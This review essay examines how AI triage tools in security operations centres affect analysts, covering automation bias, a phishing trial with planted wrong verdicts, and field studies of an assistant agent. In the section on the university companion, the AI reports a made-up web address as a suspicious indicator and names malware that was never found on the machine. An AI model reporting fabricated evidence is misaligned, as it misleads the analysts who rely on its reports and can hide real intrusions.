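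The researchers tested ContextBuddy with the simulated analysts on two public datasets of network traffic. Its suggestions raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 2.5% on one dataset and 9% on the other. Missed attacks fell by 1.5% and 10%. In about 15 cases a suggestion turned a right answer into a wrong one, and four of these appear to be attacks the simulated analyst had originally identified. These results show that the method can find useful data for a statistical model, but they are little evidence of how it would affect people, who may overlook a useful number or give too much weight to an irrelevant one.

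Singh and colleagues therefore also tested ContextBuddy on 13 people, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system before. Each person classified four alerts with all the available information and four with only the information ContextBuddy had selected. With the selected information, accuracy rose by 21.1 percentage points (the paper reports this as 21.1%), from 65.4% to 86.5%, and the average time per alert fell by 24%, from 187 to 142 seconds.

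Participants got 34 of 52 answers right when given everything and 45 of 52 when given the selection. Seven of the 11 additional right answers concerned one type of alert, harmless events that the AI tended to mistake for attacks. On real attacks, wrong answers fell from four in 26 to one in 26. This is encouraging, but the difference is only three answers, and some of the errors may have been about which kind of attack it was.

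ContextBuddy showed evidence for and against each possible classification without recommending one. Participants probably didn't just treat the best-supported classification as a verdict, since they scored 86.5%, compared with 75% for ContextBuddy alone.

Experienced analysts would probably gain less from the selection because they already know which measurements matter, while a novice facing dozens of unfamiliar ones benefits a great deal from having most of them hidden. The task also differed from the clerk's case, where the analyst has to interpret a command and find out about a macro.

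In the last round, participants could switch between ContextBuddy's selection and the full information. Accuracy fell back to 65.4%. On real attacks that were difficult for the AI, correct answers dropped from 12 of 13 with the selection alone to eight of 13. Tiredness may have contributed, because this round always came last, and participants said they struggled when the two views suggested different answers. But the benefit disappeared in the round most like real use, since analysts at work can always look beyond what a tool suggests and sometimes have to in order to catch rarer attacks.

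## What analysts do when the verdict is wrong

Analysts who get a verdict alongside the suggested steps know the tool's answer before they look at the evidence. They can still catch a wrong verdict, but only by checking evidence that seems unnecessary once they have an answer. Microsoft tested how often analysts do this by planting wrong verdicts in a trial on phishing emails. Research on other kinds of automation helps explain the results.

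### How a verdict changes the checking

People who see an answer first tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured this in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone and then, two weeks later, with an estimate from an AI. A common measure of anchoring is the weight of advice:

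weight of advice = (F − I) ÷ (A − I)

Here I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. A pathologist who first says 40%, sees 60% from the AI and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Earlier research found an average weight of about 0.3. In Rosbach and colleagues' statistical model, the AI's estimate had almost as much influence on the final answer as the pathologist's own, and its influence grew under time pressure.

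Giving weight to advice is often sensible, and the pathologists were more accurate overall with the AI. But about 7% of the time, they abandoned a correct assessment for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, though it made the errors larger. In triage, an analyst has to choose between malicious and benign, so one who gives too much weight to a wrong verdict can't be only partly wrong.

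An anchored analyst also has less reason to open the raw records. Suppose the AI labels the clerk's malicious invoice benign and adds a note about the finance macro. Word starting PowerShell fits that explanation, so the analyst may never decode the command. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024), a review of 48 articles, describes over-reliant analysts as failing to look for information that would confirm or contradict the automation.

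Security experiments provide only indirect evidence of what analysts do when the verdict is wrong. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) found that people in a simulated SOC who came to rely on an AI triage tool took less and less time to decide. This suggests that they opened fewer records, but they could also have been reading faster as they got used to the task.

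Disagreeing with a verdict also takes more effort than agreeing with it. The analyst can accept the benign verdict on the clerk's alert by clicking a button, but rejecting it means decoding the command, working out why thirty similar incidents don't settle the matter, and perhaps cutting off a colleague's laptop during the working day. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may over-rely on an aid partly because its output is hard to verify, even when no other task distracts them. They also cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical systems raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

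Training offers limited protection against wrong verdicts. The pathologists with more experience relied less on the AI, but CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in trained pilots. A little knowledge of AI may not help much either. In a national security experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), people's willingness to switch answers varied with their trust in AI, their confidence and their background in AI. The estimates imply that switching rose with AI background up to a point and then fell, possibly because a little familiarity increases people's trust in AI more than their understanding of its mistakes.

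### Microsoft's phishing trial

Bono recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft, 44 of whom had less than a year's experience. Each analyst judged 25 emails as malicious or not, and couldn't change an answer afterwards. The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Experts had examined all 93 and found 11 malicious. For each email, analysts could open a folder containing screenshots, the message text, a list of links and safe copies of any attachments.

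Bono randomly assigned the analysts to one of three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The aware group (56) saw the verdict of Microsoft's phishing agent on each email and could read its short explanation. The emails that the agent called malicious came first.
- The blind group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but without the verdicts or any mention of AI.

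The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to create the mistakes himself. He reversed the verdict on some emails and replaced each one's explanation with the agent's explanation for a similar email that the new verdict did fit. For example, a malicious email impersonating Microsoft 365 got the explanation the agent wrote for a harmless email from Microsoft 365. He also made sure no detail in the borrowed explanation obviously contradicted the email.

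Each queue contained four malicious emails and 19 harmless ones with correct verdicts, one malicious email with a planted benign verdict, and one harmless email with a planted malicious verdict. The agent's recall and precision were therefore both 80%, which Bono says is close to what Microsoft measures on large samples. The aware group was told in its instructions that the agent's malicious verdicts were right 80% of the time and its benign verdicts 95%.

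| Type of email | Analysts' response | Aware group | Control group | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right | Called it malicious | 88% | 82% | 0.37 |
| Harmless, agent right | Called it harmless | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Harmless, agent wrong | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.57 |
| Malicious, agent wrong | Called it harmless | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

Wrong malicious verdicts made little difference. Analysts who saw one called the harmless email malicious 54% of the time, compared with 48% for the control group, which saw no verdict. Wrong benign verdicts had a large effect. Each analyst had only one malicious email with a planted benign verdict, so about 26 of the 56 analysts in the aware group missed it, compared with about nine of the 52 in the control group.

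#### Whether analysts rubber-stamped the verdicts

Bono concludes in the abstract that analysts were "not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". The trial supports this, but the groups were small, so the true effect of a wrong malicious verdict could plausibly be anywhere from a 13-point drop in false alarms to a 24-point rise.

In the discussion section, Bono claims more broadly that analysts "do not simply 'rubber stamp' agent verdicts". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that a wrong benign verdict made analysts nearly three times as likely to miss a malicious email. Bono acknowledges that analysts were less diligent about emails the agent called harmless, but treats this as a reason to stop showing them those emails. For anyone worried about missed intrusions, the finding about benign verdicts matters much more than the one about malicious verdicts, because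 an analyst who accepts a wrong malicious verdict mostly wastes time.

Some of this deference was reasonable. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless email, so calling an email malicious scored better on average if the chance that it was malicious was above one in five. After a benign verdict that chance was one in 20, so even a careful analyst would have wanted fairly strong evidence before disagreeing. Pay also depended on speed, so time spent checking reduced it.

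But the same reasoning should have made analysts follow almost every malicious verdict, since these were right four times out of five. The aware group called the emails that the agent flagged as malicious only slightly more often malicious than the control group did. Analysts seem to have judged these emails for themselves, while accepting the agent's benign verdicts more readily.

The benign verdicts don't seem to have helped them tell malicious emails from harmless ones, either. Psychologists measure this ability with d′ ("d prime"):

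d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the analysts' own recall, the false alarm rate is the share of harmless emails they call malicious, and z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For emails that the agent called benign, the aware group had a hit rate of 54% and a false alarm rate of 14%, for a d′ of about 1.2. The control group's rates for the same kinds of email were 83% and 35%, for a d′ of about 1.3. A benign verdict therefore made analysts more willing to answer "harmless", whether or not the email was harmless. The students who used the Eindhoven panel may have shifted in the same way, though the differences weren't significant.

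#### Time and order

Bono also reports that the aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails, and takes this as evidence that analysts used the agent to direct their own investigations. The aware group averaged 2.8 minutes per malicious email and the control group 1.9. The paper labels these times as seconds, but that would be too short to read an email and inspect its links, and only minutes match the paper's total for the whole queue. The control group's five malicious emails at 1.9 minutes and 20 harmless ones at 2.4 add up to 57.5 minutes, close to the reported 56.9. On harmless emails, the aware group averaged 1.8 minutes, but the difference from the control group's 2.4 wasn't significant.

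The extra time may have been mostly due to the order of the emails rather than the verdicts. In the aware group, four of the five malicious emails were among the first five in the queue, when analysts were fresh and still learning the task, while in the control group they could appear anywhere. The blind group saw the emails in the same order as the aware group but without the verdicts, so its times would show how much the order mattered, but the paper doesn't report them.

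The order of the emails could also have contributed to the misses. The malicious email with the planted benign verdict always came after the first five, among 19 harmless ones, so an analyst could have relaxed by the time it appeared. The blind group's miss rate on that email would help here too, but the paper doesn't report it. Analysts using a real product get the verdicts and the sorted queue together, so the combined effect is still relevant to a security team. But the 46% may overstate a verdict's effect in an unsorted queue.

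### How good the tool has to be

Restated for missed attacks, the earlier formula for accuracy with guidance becomes:

team miss rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Here r is the tool's recall, a is the share of attacks that analysts miss when the tool correctly calls them malicious, and b is the share they miss when it wrongly calls them benign. In the phishing trial, a was 12% and b was 46%. The control group missed 18% of the malicious emails that the agent classified correctly and 17% of those with a planted benign verdict.

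Guidance therefore saved 6 percentage points (18 − 12) on attacks that the agent recognised and cost 29 points (46 − 17) on attacks that it didn't. It breaks even when the two effects cancel out:

r × 6 = (1 − r) × 29, so r = 29 ÷ 35 ≈ 0.83

The team would miss more attacks with the guidance than without it if the agent's recall were below about 83%. Its recall in the trial was 80%. At that level, analysts who reviewed every email would miss 18.8% of attacks with the agent's help and 17.8% without it.

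The break-even point is much less certain than it looks. The difference between 12% and 18% wasn't statistically significant. If it was due to chance, guidance doesn't help with the attacks that the tool recognises, and would break even only if the tool missed no attacks. If the true difference was 12 points instead of 6, the break-even recall would fall to about 71%. The paper also gives two figures for the control group's recall. Its results by type of email imply that the group found about 82% of malicious emails, but its main table says 79%. Using the lower figure for both kinds of attack would reduce the break-even recall to about 74%.

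The planted mistakes may affect analysts differently from real ones, because they were on emails that the agent had classified correctly. Emails that fool an agent, such as a near-perfect copy of a supplier's invoice, may be harder for people too. If so, unaided analysts would miss more than 17% of them, and a wrong verdict would do less additional harm. But a real mistake comes with an explanation written for that email, which may be more persuasive than one taken from another email.

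The formula also leaves out the drop in false alarms, a clear benefit of the guidance. In a queue with 20 harmless emails, the control group called about seven malicious and the aware group about three. In a SOC, each false alarm might lead to an unnecessary investigation, and analysts could spend the time saved on alerts that nobody would otherwise open.

### If the tool closes what it calls benign

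When Bono wrote his paper, Microsoft's phishing agent closed the emails it classified as harmless, so analysts reviewed only the ones it flagged as malicious. Nobody in the trial worked this way. The aware group judged all 25 emails, and Bono later estimated the effect of automatic closure by combining analysts' answers on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest.

With automatic closure, the team misses every attack that the tool labels benign, so b becomes 100%. A wrong benign verdict then raises the miss rate by 83 points instead of 29, and the break-even recall rises to 83 ÷ 89, or about 93% (90% with the lower figure for the control group). The table applies the trial's rates to 100 attacks.

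| Tool's recall | Missed without AI | Missed when analysts review everything | Missed with automatic closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18 | 26 | 47 |
| 80% | 18 | 19 | 30 |
| 90% | 18 | 15 | 21 |
| 95% | 18 | 14 | 16 |
| 99% | 18 | 12 | 13 |

Having people review the benign verdicts prevents few misses when the tool is very good. With a tool as good as the agent in the trial, this review prevents about 11 misses per 100 attacks.

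Microsoft's claim that analysts identify 6.5 times as many malicious emails comes from the estimate for automatic closure. It counts malicious emails found per minute of analysts' time, and assumes that 12% of emails are malicious and that the agent makes no mistakes. By Bono's calculation, 83% of the gain comes from not having to read the emails the agent closes, and 17% from seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations. If 20% of emails are malicious and the agent's precision and recall are 80%, the figure falls to 3.1. The total number of malicious emails found rises much less, because even with a perfect agent, recall rises only from 79% to 88%. Precision necessarily rises from 42% to 100%, because analysts who see only malicious emails can't raise a false alarm.

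With the less accurate agent, average recall was 70%, compared with 79% for the control group. Analysts with under a year's experience tended to find more malicious emails, perhaps because they do more phishing triage in their daily work, and the aware group had fewer of them. After adjusting for this, Bono estimates that recall fell by 4 points, which wasn't significant, and concludes that the gains in productivity "imply no protection costs". One of the trial's stated aims was to see whether recall would stay within a narrow band of the manual result, such as 3 points either way. Bono's conclusion is too strong because an estimated fall of 4 points, from groups of this size, is compatible with either no loss or a serious one.

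Analysts disagreed with 54% of the agent's wrong benign verdicts, which undercuts Bono's argument that reviewing benign verdicts offers minimal protection because analysts are likely to agree with the agent anyway. The time that review takes is a more convincing reason to close these emails without it. In the trial's queue, analysts took about 36 minutes to read 20 emails with benign verdicts and would catch a malicious one in about every other batch of 20, so each catch took a little over an hour, which may well be worth it. If only one benign verdict in 892 were wrong, as with the imaginary aid in the first section, each catch would take about 50 hours at the same speed, even if analysts stayed as alert as they were in the trial.

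In *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 SOC analysts, who preferred tasks to be either entirely human or fully automated and showed little interest in anything in between. Reviewing a long run of benign verdicts that are nearly always right is the sort of shared task they seem to dislike.

### Other experiments with fallible aids

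People also err by ignoring good advice. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied 34 non-experts classifying emails and 24 classifying samples of network traffic. The traffic group knew about computer science and security but had never done intrusion detection. Everyone judged half the items alone and half while putting questions to a language model assistant.

People working alone missed 41% of the intrusions in the network traffic. With the assistant they missed 25%, even though the assistant by itself missed half, so they did more than copy its answers. But they always did the traffic task alone first, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. There were also only four traffic samples, two of them intrusions, and the ones people judged with help may have been easier. On the emails, where the order varied, misses fell less, from 9% to 6%.

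Tariq and colleagues also counted 28 cases in which participants corrected a wrong answer after correct advice, eight in which they gave up a right answer for wrong advice, and 14 in which they kept a wrong answer despite correct advice. Ignoring good advice therefore led to more wrong answers in this study than following bad advice. However, participants had few chances to follow bad advice, because only 9% of the assistant's responses on emails and 13% on traffic were wrong. Many of its other responses were inconclusive, and an inconclusive response gives people more reason to look for themselves than a verdict does.

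On the email task, the odds of users following advice were nearly five times higher when the assistant stated it firmly, although firmer wording adds no evidence. Malamas and Koutras also found that people were more likely to accept recommendations in assertive language, sometimes even people who had been sceptical until then. By this standard, a sample explanation in Bono's paper is persuasive. It includes the statement "all analysis found no evidence of phishing, scam, or malware", although it also mentions that the sender had never written before and that the domain's reputation was unknown.

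Advice can still mislead people when it leaves out the verdict. In *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, Saka, Vakali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 489 people online and gave them either generic advice about phishing, advice based on features of the particular email, or a realistic version of that email-specific advice with some mistakes. Email-specific advice worked better than generic advice, but mistakes in it could lower people's accuracy.

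#### What analysts learn from the tool's mistakes

Experience with a tool should help analysts learn when to doubt it, though what they learn depends on which mistakes they notice. Human-factors researchers distinguish compliance, acting when an aid gives a warning, from reliance, doing nothing when it doesn't. Misses mainly reduce reliance. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, but they can reduce reliance too. In *Automation Error Type and Methods of Communicating Automation Reliability Affect Trust*, Chen, Mishler and Hu (2021) studied error type in cybersecurity together with how people learn about an aid's reliability.

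In a SOC, analysts get much better feedback on false alarms than on misses. An analyst who follows a wrong malicious verdict may find out within the hour, when the clerk's manager calls to ask why the laptop has no network connection, but one who closes an alert because of a wrong benign verdict may never hear about it again. Over months, this could make analysts suspicious of malicious verdicts and comfortable with benign ones, whatever the tool's actual error rates. The analysts in the phishing trial showed a similar pattern within a single session, so months of uneven feedback can't be the only cause, but they might strengthen it.

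Malamas and Koutras studied how trust develops over a series of alerts. Some participants accepted the tool's recommendations more and more often, and described their later decisions as "obvious". Others met a misleading recommendation early and kept checking and overriding the tool even after it improved. Participants tended to stay in whichever habit they had formed, and a serious failure was more likely to change their minds than a gradual improvement.

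These results are suggestive, but they are reported without statistical tests, and not all the participants were professional analysts. Malamas and Koutras gave everyone the same alerts in the same order, and the tool behaved identically each time, so everyone should have met the same early mistakes. The people who stayed sceptical may therefore have been the ones who noticed those mistakes, perhaps because they were more careful to begin with.

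### From emails to endpoint alerts

Benign verdicts probably make analysts check endpoint alerts less, too. These analysts also get a verdict and a short explanation in a queue of mostly harmless items, and people over-rely on automated advice in fields as different as pathology and aviation. The size of the effect is harder to predict.

Checking an endpoint alert usually takes more effort than checking a phishing email. In the phishing trial, all the evidence for an email was in one folder, and analysts needed about two minutes. At the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues found that existing tools helped with individual lookups but did little to combine the results. If the extra effort discourages analysts from disagreeing with an EDR tool, they would miss more than 46% of the attacks it wrongly calls benign.

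Endpoint analysts would also see wrong benign verdicts less often. In the phishing trial, one benign verdict in 20 was wrong, and the analysts had just read this in their instructions. In an endpoint queue where attacks are rare, an analyst might accept hundreds of correct benign verdicts before seeing a wrong one, probably without being told how often to expect one.

On the other hand, analysts at work know things that the trial's participants couldn't. Someone from outside Microsoft can't know whether an employee was expecting a particular document, but an analyst in the clerk's company may know that the finance macro runs only at the end of the month. An endpoint attack may also trigger further alerts, which give the team another chance to catch it. A wrong answer in the trial lost the analyst a few points, whereas at work it could let an intruder in. According to the *International AI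 Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface.

These differences could change the result. If greater effort and rarer mistakes raised b from 46% to 70%, and the trial's other figures stayed the same, the break-even recall would be about 90%. If local knowledge lowered b to 30%, the break-even recall would be about 68%. Microsoft's Guided Response had a recall of 81% in its best region. At that recall, it would reduce missed intrusions in a team that checks benign verdicts well and increase them in a team that doesn't.

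## What analysts do with the guidance at work

In the phishing trial, Bono knew which verdicts were wrong because he had planted the errors. Researchers who watch analysts at work rarely know the right answer, but they can see when analysts choose to use a tool, what they keep from its output and what they change. The most detailed record of how analysts use such a tool comes from the university SOC where Banstola and colleagues built an AI assistant they call a companion.

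Two PhD students worked there as first-tier analysts during 14 months of fieldwork. Most of their colleagues were also students, who worked 10 to 20 hours a week and stayed for a year or two. The companion is an agent that runs its own searches and drafts the report an analyst files when closing a ticket (the SOC's record of an alert). For the last four months, other analysts with at least six months' experience could choose to use it on live alerts. The researchers didn't offer it to newer analysts, who were more likely to overlook its mistakes. The alerts the study describes concern network traffic, so they only partly resemble the clerk's case.

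Analysts hardly used the companion at first, bringing it three tickets in more than four weeks. They were used to attaching screenshots of every lookup to their reports, but the companion gave them only text. One analyst insisted on repeating each query by hand. The researchers then made the companion capture a screenshot of every page it consulted, and its share of the SOC's tickets rose from near zero to 48% in the last four weeks. By the end of July 2026, six analysts had used it on 108 tickets, and three of the six accounted for 100 of them.

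### What analysts kept and what they changed

The analysts reused some or all of the companion's text in 98 of the 108 closing reports (91%), copying the draft essentially word for word in 35. They wrote the other ten reports themselves. They kept the companion's verdict less often, on 72 tickets (67%), and its recommended action on 74 (69%). On the 34 tickets where they didn't keep the recommended action, they cut it from the report and closed the ticket with no action, often leaving the rest of the draft unchanged.

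The paper's counts show how the verdicts changed:

| Companion's verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 71 | 13 | 24 | 108 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them to something less serious, and never changed a benign verdict. Banstola and colleagues say that their observations seem to ease the worry that analysts trust AI too much, and the changes do show that these analysts weren't copying verdicts blindly. But downgrading an alert also saves work, so almost all the evidence of independence comes from tickets where disagreeing with the companion meant doing less. It doesn't show whether analysts would catch an attack that the companion had labelled benign. In the phishing trial, too, analysts judged the malicious verdicts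 for themselves and accepted the benign ones more readily.

Many of the downgrades had a sensible explanation. Of the 26 uncertain tickets that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from one detection rule that matches connections to Cloudflare's tunnel service, which lets people outside a network reach something inside it. Attackers use such tunnels to control infected machines, but students who run their own devices also set up tunnels, and the analysts knew this. Banstola and colleagues attribute the companion's uncertainty to missing background knowledge rather than bad reasoning.

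That seems fair, but a particular tunnel may not be innocent even if most tunnels on a campus are. The companion normally looks up the device and its owner, which would help an analyst decide whether an innocent explanation is plausible. The paper doesn't report how often analysts used that information before closing these tickets.

On 26 tickets, the analyst also deleted the companion's statement of uncertainty and filed a benign verdict. Anyone who reads the report later, perhaps because the same device has triggered another alert, will see a firmer conclusion than the draft contained. If a tool like Guided Response learned from these tickets, it would treat all 26 as clear examples of harmless activity.

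Analysts could rewrite the companion's instructions, including the order of its searches, when it should drop a line of inquiry, and the layout of its report. Banstola and colleagues measured how closely the final reports matched the drafts, on a scale where two independently written reports about the same ticket score about 50%. The median was 98% when analysts had written their own instructions and 70% when they used the original ones. Banstola and colleagues conclude that analysts trust a tool more when they can shape it. But a draft that already used an analyst's preferred layout would score higher even if trust hadn't changed.

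Personal instructions can also make the companion repeat an analyst's shortcuts in every investigation. Some analysts in this SOC stopped looking up outside addresses once the traffic had an innocent explanation, such as a routine software update. This usually saves time, but if the companion did the same on every ticket, it would help an attacker whose traffic imitates an update.

### The seven direct conflicts

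On seven tickets, the companion's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these a clear error by the companion. In that case, a Windows machine had contacted a legitimate website that shows visitors their own internet address. The detection rule matches such visits because some password-stealing malware uses these sites to find out where a victim is. The alert included a background link to a page about one sample of that malware on VirusTotal, a public database of suspicious files. The companion treated the sample as though it had been found on the machine and named the malware in its report, although the same report recorded no matching program activity there.

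Screenshots wouldn't have prevented this mistake. The companion did look up the malware on VirusTotal, so a screenshot would have shown a genuine result for a dangerous file. To catch the mistake, the analyst had to notice that nothing connected the file to the machine.

The researchers class the other six conflicts as judgement calls. Five depended on how much weight to give an outside address's clean reputation when its traffic matched a pattern of malicious activity. In four of those, the firewall had dropped incoming traffic because its contents matched known command-and-control patterns. The traffic came from the clouds of large providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the addresses had no bad reputation. The companion still classified the traffic as malicious, while the analysts closed the tickets as benign because the firewall had stopped it.

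A clean reputation is weak evidence here, since an attacker can rent a server from the same providers. But the analysts' main reason was that the traffic hadn't got through. They seem to have been deciding whether anyone needed to act, while the companion was classifying what the sender had tried to do. Both answers could be right. If the firewall did stop everything, closing the ticket without action missed no intrusion. But "malicious, blocked" would have been a more useful label than "benign", because a colleague who later searches for earlier attempts against the same server may skip tickets marked benign.

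The paper doesn't explain the sixth judgement call, so readers can't assess it. The researchers who sorted the conflicts into errors and judgement calls had also built the companion, and they acknowledge that this could bias their interpretation.

An earlier ticket from the same SOC shows a more convincing way to overrule the tool, using evidence from the traffic itself. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026) describes an alert about a possible attack on a web server's database through a command called REVERSE. The companion classified the alert as malicious, citing the detection rule and bad reputation reports, and recommended isolating the server. When the analyst told it to examine the traffic, it found a request for an ordinary image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name and changed its verdict to a likely false positive. However, this analyst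 had helped build the tool.

### An indicator that didn't exist

On one of the Cloudflare tunnel tickets, the companion's report flagged a web address as suspicious. The model had made up the address, which fitted the pattern in the alert but did not appear there or in any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

In the draft, the invented address looked no different from a real one. If the analyst had kept it, a colleague might have blocked it or searched other machines for it. The search would have found nothing, and the colleague could have concluded that no other machine was affected. An invented indicator can therefore contribute to a missed intrusion even when it makes the original alert look more serious.

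The discovery shows that one analyst stayed vigilant, though Banstola and colleagues take it as a sign that analysts in general did. Analysts sent the companion a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets, and only one of those messages asked it to account for its method or source. The researchers had the full record of searches and found no other invention of this kind, which is more reassuring than the analyst's catch. However, they don't say whether they compared every factual claim in every draft with that record.

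### Why agreement doesn't show who was right

When two people reach the same verdict separately, their agreement is some evidence that it is correct. An analyst who reads the companion's draft first isn't judging separately, because the draft may have caused the agreement. If analysts accepted every verdict without reading further, agreement would be 100% however bad the companion was. Banstola and colleagues say their analysts weren't independent judges of its accuracy, and suggest hiring others to redo some tickets.

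Analysts' complete agreement with the 38 benign verdicts is weak evidence that the companion made no mistakes, because analysts might also have accepted one or two verdicts that missed an attack. If they accepted each wrong verdict with a probability of 46%, as in the phishing trial, they would accept a single wrong verdict 46% of the time and both of two wrong verdicts about 21% of the time (0.46 × 0.46).

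Disagreement with the companion also doesn't show that the analyst was right. The analysts knew more about the campus, but the study has no later check on whether the alerts they downgraded were harmless. They also chose which tickets to bring to the companion, so they may have avoided unusual ones, where both they and the tool would probably make more mistakes. The university had not officially adopted the companion, so analysts used it at their own risk. The researchers wonder whether analysts would stay as cautious if their managers approved it.

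### The time saving

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the companion saved its three heaviest users 30–50% of the time spent on each ticket. They could time only the tickets handled with the companion, so the comparison depends on what analysts remembered about working by hand.

| Analyst | Median time with the companion | Analyst's own estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes |
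| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new kind of ticket |
| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for routine tickets, 20–30 for complex ones |

The measured times include interruptions, so they overstate the work. But novices in Microsoft's Copilot trial greatly overestimated the time they had saved, which is a reason to distrust such estimates. A5's figures are consistent with a large saving only if most of the tickets were complex.

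The workshop paper with the REVERSE example describes an earlier version of the same companion in the same SOC, so it is not an independent source for the time saving. The two researchers handled eight tickets twice, once by hand and once with the companion, and report an average saving of about 40%. Their published times total 105 minutes by hand and 68 with the companion, a saving of 36%. Whoever handles a ticket a second time already knows what is in it, so it is fairer to compare only the first attempts. These averaged 15.9 minutes by hand and 10 with the companion, a saving of 37%. This supports the later estimate, though there were only four tickets on each side and the analysts had built the tool themselves.

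A time saving of about a third is therefore plausible for this SOC. Its effect on missed intrusions depends on how analysts use that time. One analyst said that the companion left more time "for going more in depth on the ticket", which could help a team catch attacks. The researchers didn't measure whether analysts investigated more deeply.

### What analysts ask a chatbot

The companion gave a verdict whether or not the analyst wanted one. Analysts behave rather differently when they can ask for whatever they like. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to OpenAI's GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems.

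About 31% of the queries were about understanding, analysing or writing commands, and 22% were about drafting or editing text, according to a summary of the study by Ndichu and colleagues. In a typical query, an analyst pasted in a command and asked what it was doing. Most conversations were short, and 41% were a single exchange. The researchers conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and made the important decisions themselves. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*, an account by the agency that employed most of the researchers, also emphasises that analysts preferred evidence and context they could use in their own decisions.

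This is encouraging, but analysts in this set-up had little reason to ask GPT-4 for a verdict. It had no access to the SOC's systems or the internet, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. It could explain a command but couldn't find out whether the finance department used it. A tool that has already searched the telemetry can give a much better-informed verdict, which analysts may be much more tempted to follow.

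An explanation can also lead an analyst to a verdict without stating one. If the analyst on the clerk's alert asked GPT-4 about the encoded command and was told that it fetched a price list, the obvious next step would be to close the alert. If the explanation was wrong, the analyst would miss the attack but, in the study's terms, would still have made the decision alone. Singh and colleagues described what analysts asked but didn't evaluate the answers, so their study can't show how often this happened.

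The participants had volunteered, and a few heavy users sent a large share of the queries. But more recent evidence suggests that the general pattern has lasted. In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts about language models in security work, written between December 2022 and September 2025. The people posting mostly described using the models to support their own decisions, and rarely letting them handle a threat from beginning to end. Their complaints included the time it took to verify the output. The researchers couldn't confirm that they were security professionals, and what people post about a tool may not match how they use it at work.

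Analysts can also come to use tools regularly for narrower jobs. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes how two PhD students spent six months in a multinational company's SOC, working with 18 staff to develop tools for finding an incident's root cause, discovering which machines the company had, and writing database queries. The staff were sceptical at first but later kept using the tools. As at the university, the researchers changed the tools repeatedly in response to staff feedback, which few companies can expect from a vendor.

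### What practitioners worry about

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* reports interviews, held between January 2025 and April 2026, with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations: seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers and three people who test defences by attacking them. The interviewers asked them to rate five risks of using language models in a SOC: invented information, bias, declining performance over time, leaks of private data, and over-reliance. Almost all gave over-reliance the highest rating.

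The interviewees feared over-reliance on AI mainly because it could lead a SOC to miss attacks. For years, SOC staff had complained most about false alarms. As they hand more decisions to a model, the interviewees worry more about attacks that the model wrongly dismisses. The security chief of one large company said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." The interviews are evidence of what practitioners fear, but the interviewers didn't measure missed attacks. They had also brought up over-reliance themselves, which may have made it more prominent in people's minds.

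The interviewees blamed over-reliance mostly on people and working conditions, such as inexperience, fatigue, time pressure, and feeling less responsible for a decision shared with a machine. A few admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. One SOC manager said the habit might start when people find that the model works well in daily life and begin using it for security. They then skip a review because that is easier, and keep skipping reviews until the model is making decisions that nobody chose to delegate to it.

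Most of the interviewees wanted a person to check the output before it took effect, and some described this as their normal practice. But over-reliance is exactly a failure of that check, so requiring it on paper doesn't solve the problem. They also suggested:

- approval by a second person, or a second model that looks for the first one's mistakes;
- more information for the model about the organisation, so that it makes fewer errors;
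- reasons and sources with each answer;
- clear rules and regular training.

More information would have helped in one manager's SOC, where a model kept flagging the nightly backups as stolen data. One engineer argued that over-reliance wouldn't matter if the model never made errors, which is true, but analysts may check a model's output less when it makes only a few errors. Another engineer pointed out that a model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer, so explanations might make over-reliance worse.

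Most people also recommended techniques they had not used. Nearly all suggested retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents, such as past incidents, and adds them to the prompt, but only one reported using it. Many proposed training a model further on security data, but none had done so.

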